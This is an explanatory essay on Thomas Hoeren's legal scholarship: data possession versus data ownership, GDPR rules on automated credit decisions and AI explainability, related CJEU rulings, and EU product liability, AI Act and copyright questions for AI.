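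In 2017 a working group of the German states' justice ministers opposed data ownership. According to Hoeren (2019), in *Datenbesitz statt Dateneigentum*, the group found that no such right existed and that none was needed. It called the existing protection a patchwork but saw no serious gaps. ITM was working on the same question in ABIDA, a research project on big data. The project's report on rights in data discusses a new right for data producers and a wider database right as possible reforms.

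Hoeren changed his mind about data ownership, but not steadily. In spring 2018 he wrote in *A new approach to data property?* that the EU's directive on trade secrets exposed the problems of an absolute right to data. But *Data Ownership* (Boerding, Culik and colleagues, 2018), which he wrote with six others, argued that European property law already had enough common principles to support the concept of data ownership. It compared the GDPR's right to erasure with an owner's power to exclude others, though the comparison is limited because the right covers only personal data and has many exceptions. The article is dated 31 December 2018. In the January 2019 issue of MMR, Hoeren proposed "data possession instead of data ownership".

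Possession in German law means actual control, whether or not the possessor is entitled to it. A tenant possesses a flat that belongs to the landlord, and the law protects the tenant against intruders. Possession of data would be a weaker right than ownership, held by whoever controls the data. But the Civil Code refers to possession of a thing, and Hoeren accepted that data are not things. He also left open what counts as control over data.

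He found a precedent in early patent law. Hermann Isay had argued that an inventor can possess an invention, and in 1921 Julius Seligsohn wrote of possessing a secret. Because someone who shares a secret still has it, Seligsohn refused to apply the Code's rules on possession in full. Data raises the same difficulty. If ten firms hold copies of the same driving data, possession may protect each of them against a hacker, but it doesn't determine which firm may sell the data.

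In the 2020 chapter, Hoeren himself doubted that anyone still needed the concept. Germany was about to pass an act on trade secrets, which protects valuable information if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Merely recording data doesn't meet that requirement, but encrypting them and binding recipients to confidentiality may. The holder is whoever lawfully controls the secret, even if someone else created it. Hoeren noted that the act lacked rules on transferring secrets and on what happens to them in an insolvency. Still, he thought it could cover Daimler's recorders, and that an exclusive right to data would then be secondary.

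The appeal court in Brandenburg reached a similar result in November 2019. It held that data are not things and refused to extend the rules on ownership to them by analogy. Hoeren had earlier made the idea of data ownership popular, but the court cited his article on data possession in support of its decision, as he showed a Brazilian audience in *Lei de dados da UE e direitos de dados* (Hoeren, 2023).

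### Access and contracts

Those slides, from the 2023 meeting of CODAIP, a Brazilian copyright congress, begin with Volkswagen cars and the batteries of the electric Golf. Their main subject is the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The act gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate, and manufacturers need a contract with the user before they may use non-personal data. It does not assign ownership of the data.

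Hoeren had several objections to the draft. It required data holders to grant access but defined a data holder as the person who has to grant access, which was circular. It also did not make clear which user decides whether a particular piece of data goes to a third party when several people use the same car. Companies also have to separate personal from non-personal data correctly. If a company wrongly treats engine data as personal and withholds them, it breaks the Data Act. If it wrongly treats a driver's data as non-personal and passes them on, it may break the GDPR.

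In November 2024 ITM finished *European Data Law*, a free book in English, and announced a German edition with the publisher de Gruyter. No general rule assigns data to an owner, so companies have to settle much of the question by contract. Hoeren has taught the drafting of data and AI contracts at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. In an article for the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*, he described Huawei's 5G project in Barcelona as a test of whether the EU's openness can be reconciled with China's security-centred approach to data.

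### When a computer refuses a phone contract

By then Hoeren had been writing about AI for several years. In early 2018, shortly before the GDPR began to apply, he and Maurice Niehoff, a research associate at ITM, published an article on automated decisions. Cambridge University Press later published an English version.

Suppose a woman applies online for a phone contract. The operator's computer gets her score from a credit agency and rejects her within seconds. What can she demand?

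Hoeren and Niehoff begin *KI und Datenschutz* with Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A decision still counts as solely automated if an employee merely clicks "OK", because otherwise any company could avoid the rule. The employee has to consider the substance of the case. It also makes no difference if people trained or corrected the system beforehand, which Hoeren and Niehoff compare to maintenance. They think the article is meant to ensure that a human makes the final decision in every case, so that applicants are not treated as mere collections of input data.

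However, the ban has wide exceptions. A company may use automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, allowed by law or made with the person's express consent. Hoeren and Niehoff therefore call the ban a blunt sword and put more weight on Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to tell people about automated decisions without being asked, and Article 15 lets people ask. In each case, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

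Most German commentators took this to mean the principle behind a decision, not the formula. The Federal Court of Justice had decided in 2014, under the old law, that SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, could keep its scoring formula secret. But the GDPR's preamble says that trade secrets must not lead to a refusal of all information, so Hoeren and Niehoff wanted the courts to weigh the interests in each case, and thought that a company might sometimes have to hand over the algorithm. They added that this would not endanger the company's secret, since a competitor would still need the source code. That is hard to accept for a credit score, because a competitor that knows the criteria and their weights can write the code itself.

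### How much explanation does a company owe?

With AI, even the formula may not help, because the developers of a neural network often can't say how it reaches a result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection Law*, Hoeren and Niehoff therefore call the GDPR "far too one-dimensional" and say that its drafters had not considered opaque, self-learning systems.

Hoeren and Niehoff considered several ways to explain a neural network's decision to reject an applicant. The company could publish the network in its original state, but if the network has kept learning, that state may have little in common with the version that rejected the applicant. They overstated this problem, because a company can stop a model from learning once it is in use, or keep a record of each version. The company could also disclose the training data, but these don't show what the network learned from them. A third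 method traces a result back through the network and marks the parts of the input that influenced it. When a program recognises a dog in a photograph, for instance, this method may highlight the snout. Hoeren and Niehoff doubted that it would work as well for decisions that don't involve images.

They preferred a method called LIME. It varies the applicant's details slightly, records how the result changes and builds a simple model that approximates the complex one for cases close to hers. In their example of a refused credit check, LIME might show that the decisive criteria were "unemployed", "debt" and "SCHUFA entry". The applicant can then check whether these are true and whether they are fair grounds for refusing her.

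Hoeren and Niehoff consider such an approximation sufficient if it reflects the state of the art and the company admits that it is only an approximation. The network may also have used other criteria, perhaps discriminatory ones. They accept this because they think data protection law should not block innovation. The concession matters because an applicant who learns that her debts counted against her may never find out that her address did too, and a general warning about hidden criteria gives her nothing specific to contest.

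In their view, a company that can't trace a decision back to at least its core criteria can't meet its duties, so in effect it may not use the system for such decisions. The English chapter gives the maximum fine as €20,000 or four per cent of worldwide turnover, but the first figure should be €20 million.

### Two rulings from Luxembourg

Hoeren and Niehoff wrote that Article 22 applies if a phone operator calculates an applicant's score itself and rejects the applicant automatically. If an outside agency supplies the score, they thought the agency was only preparing the operator's decision and was not bound by Article 22.

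The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), a case about a refused loan. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender knows only the score, and the agency, which knows how it was calculated, would not have to explain it.

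Hoeren and Niehoff could have reached the same result from their argument about the "OK" button. If a click doesn't count as a decision because the human simply follows the machine, the real decision lies in the score. They used this argument against the company that receives the score, but not the agency that calculates it.

The judgment also cast doubt on section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the German rule on scoring. Hoeren and Niehoff had welcomed the section because it makes companies prove that their method is scientifically recognised, and they had argued that Germany had the power to keep it. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that the section was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left the decision to that court.

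They did much better on the content of the explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, closely resembles the example of the phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

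Hoeren and Niehoff had proposed something similar seven years earlier, when they asked for understandable criteria that the applicant can check. They cited the paper by Sandra Wachter and colleagues that made "what if" explanations well known, but did not develop the idea. The Court also agreed with them that trade secrets must be weighed case by case. It added a procedure in which the company shows the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides what the customer may see.

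It is unclear whether an approximation is good enough, because the Court spoke of principles "actually applied" and LIME describes only an imitation of the model. The Court also said that complexity does not release a company from its duty to explain. A lender that relies on LIME alone therefore takes a greater risk than Hoeren and Niehoff suggest.

Hoeren has kept writing about data protection. In 2025 he and Nora-Marie Fuchs published a paper on Meta's dispute with the EU over making users choose between paying and consenting to the use of their data. According to Hoeren's summary, they consider even the model's usual name, "Pay or Consent", misleading.

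### Liability for software and AI

On 6 November 2024 Hoeren spoke at CODAIP about the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU had adopted two weeks earlier. ITM's *CODAIP XVIII and product liability for AI* reports that he concentrated on the stricter liability for AI and connected devices, and that the audience of more than 300 mainly discussed the new rules on disclosing evidence.

The old directive, from 1985, made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it defined products as movable goods and electricity, so lawyers argued about whether it covered software. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

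A manufacturer now also remains responsible after the sale for whatever it still controls. If a smart heating system starts a fire after a faulty update, the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying the system was safe when it left the factory. It can also be liable if it fails to provide a necessary security update, or if a system that keeps learning becomes dangerous.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, which is difficult when the evidence consists of the manufacturer's code and logs. Under the new rules on evidence, if the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology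 makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The audience understandably wanted to discuss this, because German civil procedure has no general discovery of the American kind and a party doesn't normally have to supply its opponent with evidence.

One remaining defence generally lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Fragoso (2025), in a Brazilian study of this defence, notes that the directive lets member states restrict it.

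Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive. In December 2025, the German government adopted a bill for a new Product Liability Act to replace the 1989 act. Injured customers need this national act because a directive alone gives them no claim against a private company. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so courts will keep applying the old act to earlier products for years.

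The talk plausibly connects to Hoeren's dissertation, which had to deal with the objection that software isn't a thing, though ITM's report on the talk doesn't mention his early work. The directive removes that objection for the maker's liability. The law of sale is still needed, because the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not a firm whose accounting program calculates interest wrongly.

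### The AI Act and private law

At the European University Institute, Hoeren worked with Thomas Streinz's research group on how the AI Act interacts with general civil law. The act imposes duties on the providers and users of AI systems, backed by fines, but it doesn't entitle an injured person to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims for damages depend on product liability and national law.

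German law may let people claim compensation for breaches of the AI Act. Under section 823 of the Civil Code, a person who breaks a law meant to protect others must compensate them. Hoeren had already pointed to this route for section 303a, the criminal provision on altering data. Lawyers now have to work out which duties in the AI Act protect individuals in this sense and which serve only the public at large. The Product Liability Directive also connects safety rules to compensation, because a court presumes a product is defective if it violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

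The act also raises questions for universities, which may be users of AI systems or, if they offer their own, providers with heavier duties. A notice on ITM's blog recommends a legal opinion on this from KI:edu.nrw, a project on AI in higher education in North Rhine-Westphalia. The notice does not name the opinion's author, so it doesn't show whether Hoeren wrote it.

That same winter, ITM presented a paper on quantum computing by Hoeren and Pinelli. According to Hoeren's blog, they argue that quantum computing combined with AI fundamentally changes the legal position in data protection, evidence and product liability. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, so someone who copies encrypted patient files now might be able to read them later. It could also be used to forge some digital signatures, which courts accept as evidence that a document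 is genuine.

In his 2026 talks, Hoeren turned mainly to copyright. At a seminar for judges in Priekuļi, Latvia, on 8 and 9 September, he spoke about training AI on protected works. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out, which for online works must be done in a machine-readable form. Judges have to decide whether this exception covers training generative AI and whether a model that can reproduce a text contains a copy of it. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies and that the exception did not cover them.

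The German-Georgian conference on 21 October brought together researchers from Georgia, Germany and Italy. Its six groups discussed training data, AI-generated evidence and liability for AI output. Two weeks later, at the twentieth CODAIP, Hoeren spoke about the boundaries between AI and copyright law. ITM's short notices on these events give his subjects but not his conclusions. The institute and the University of Hagen have also set up a research group on AI and copyright, in which three doctoral students are writing their theses.
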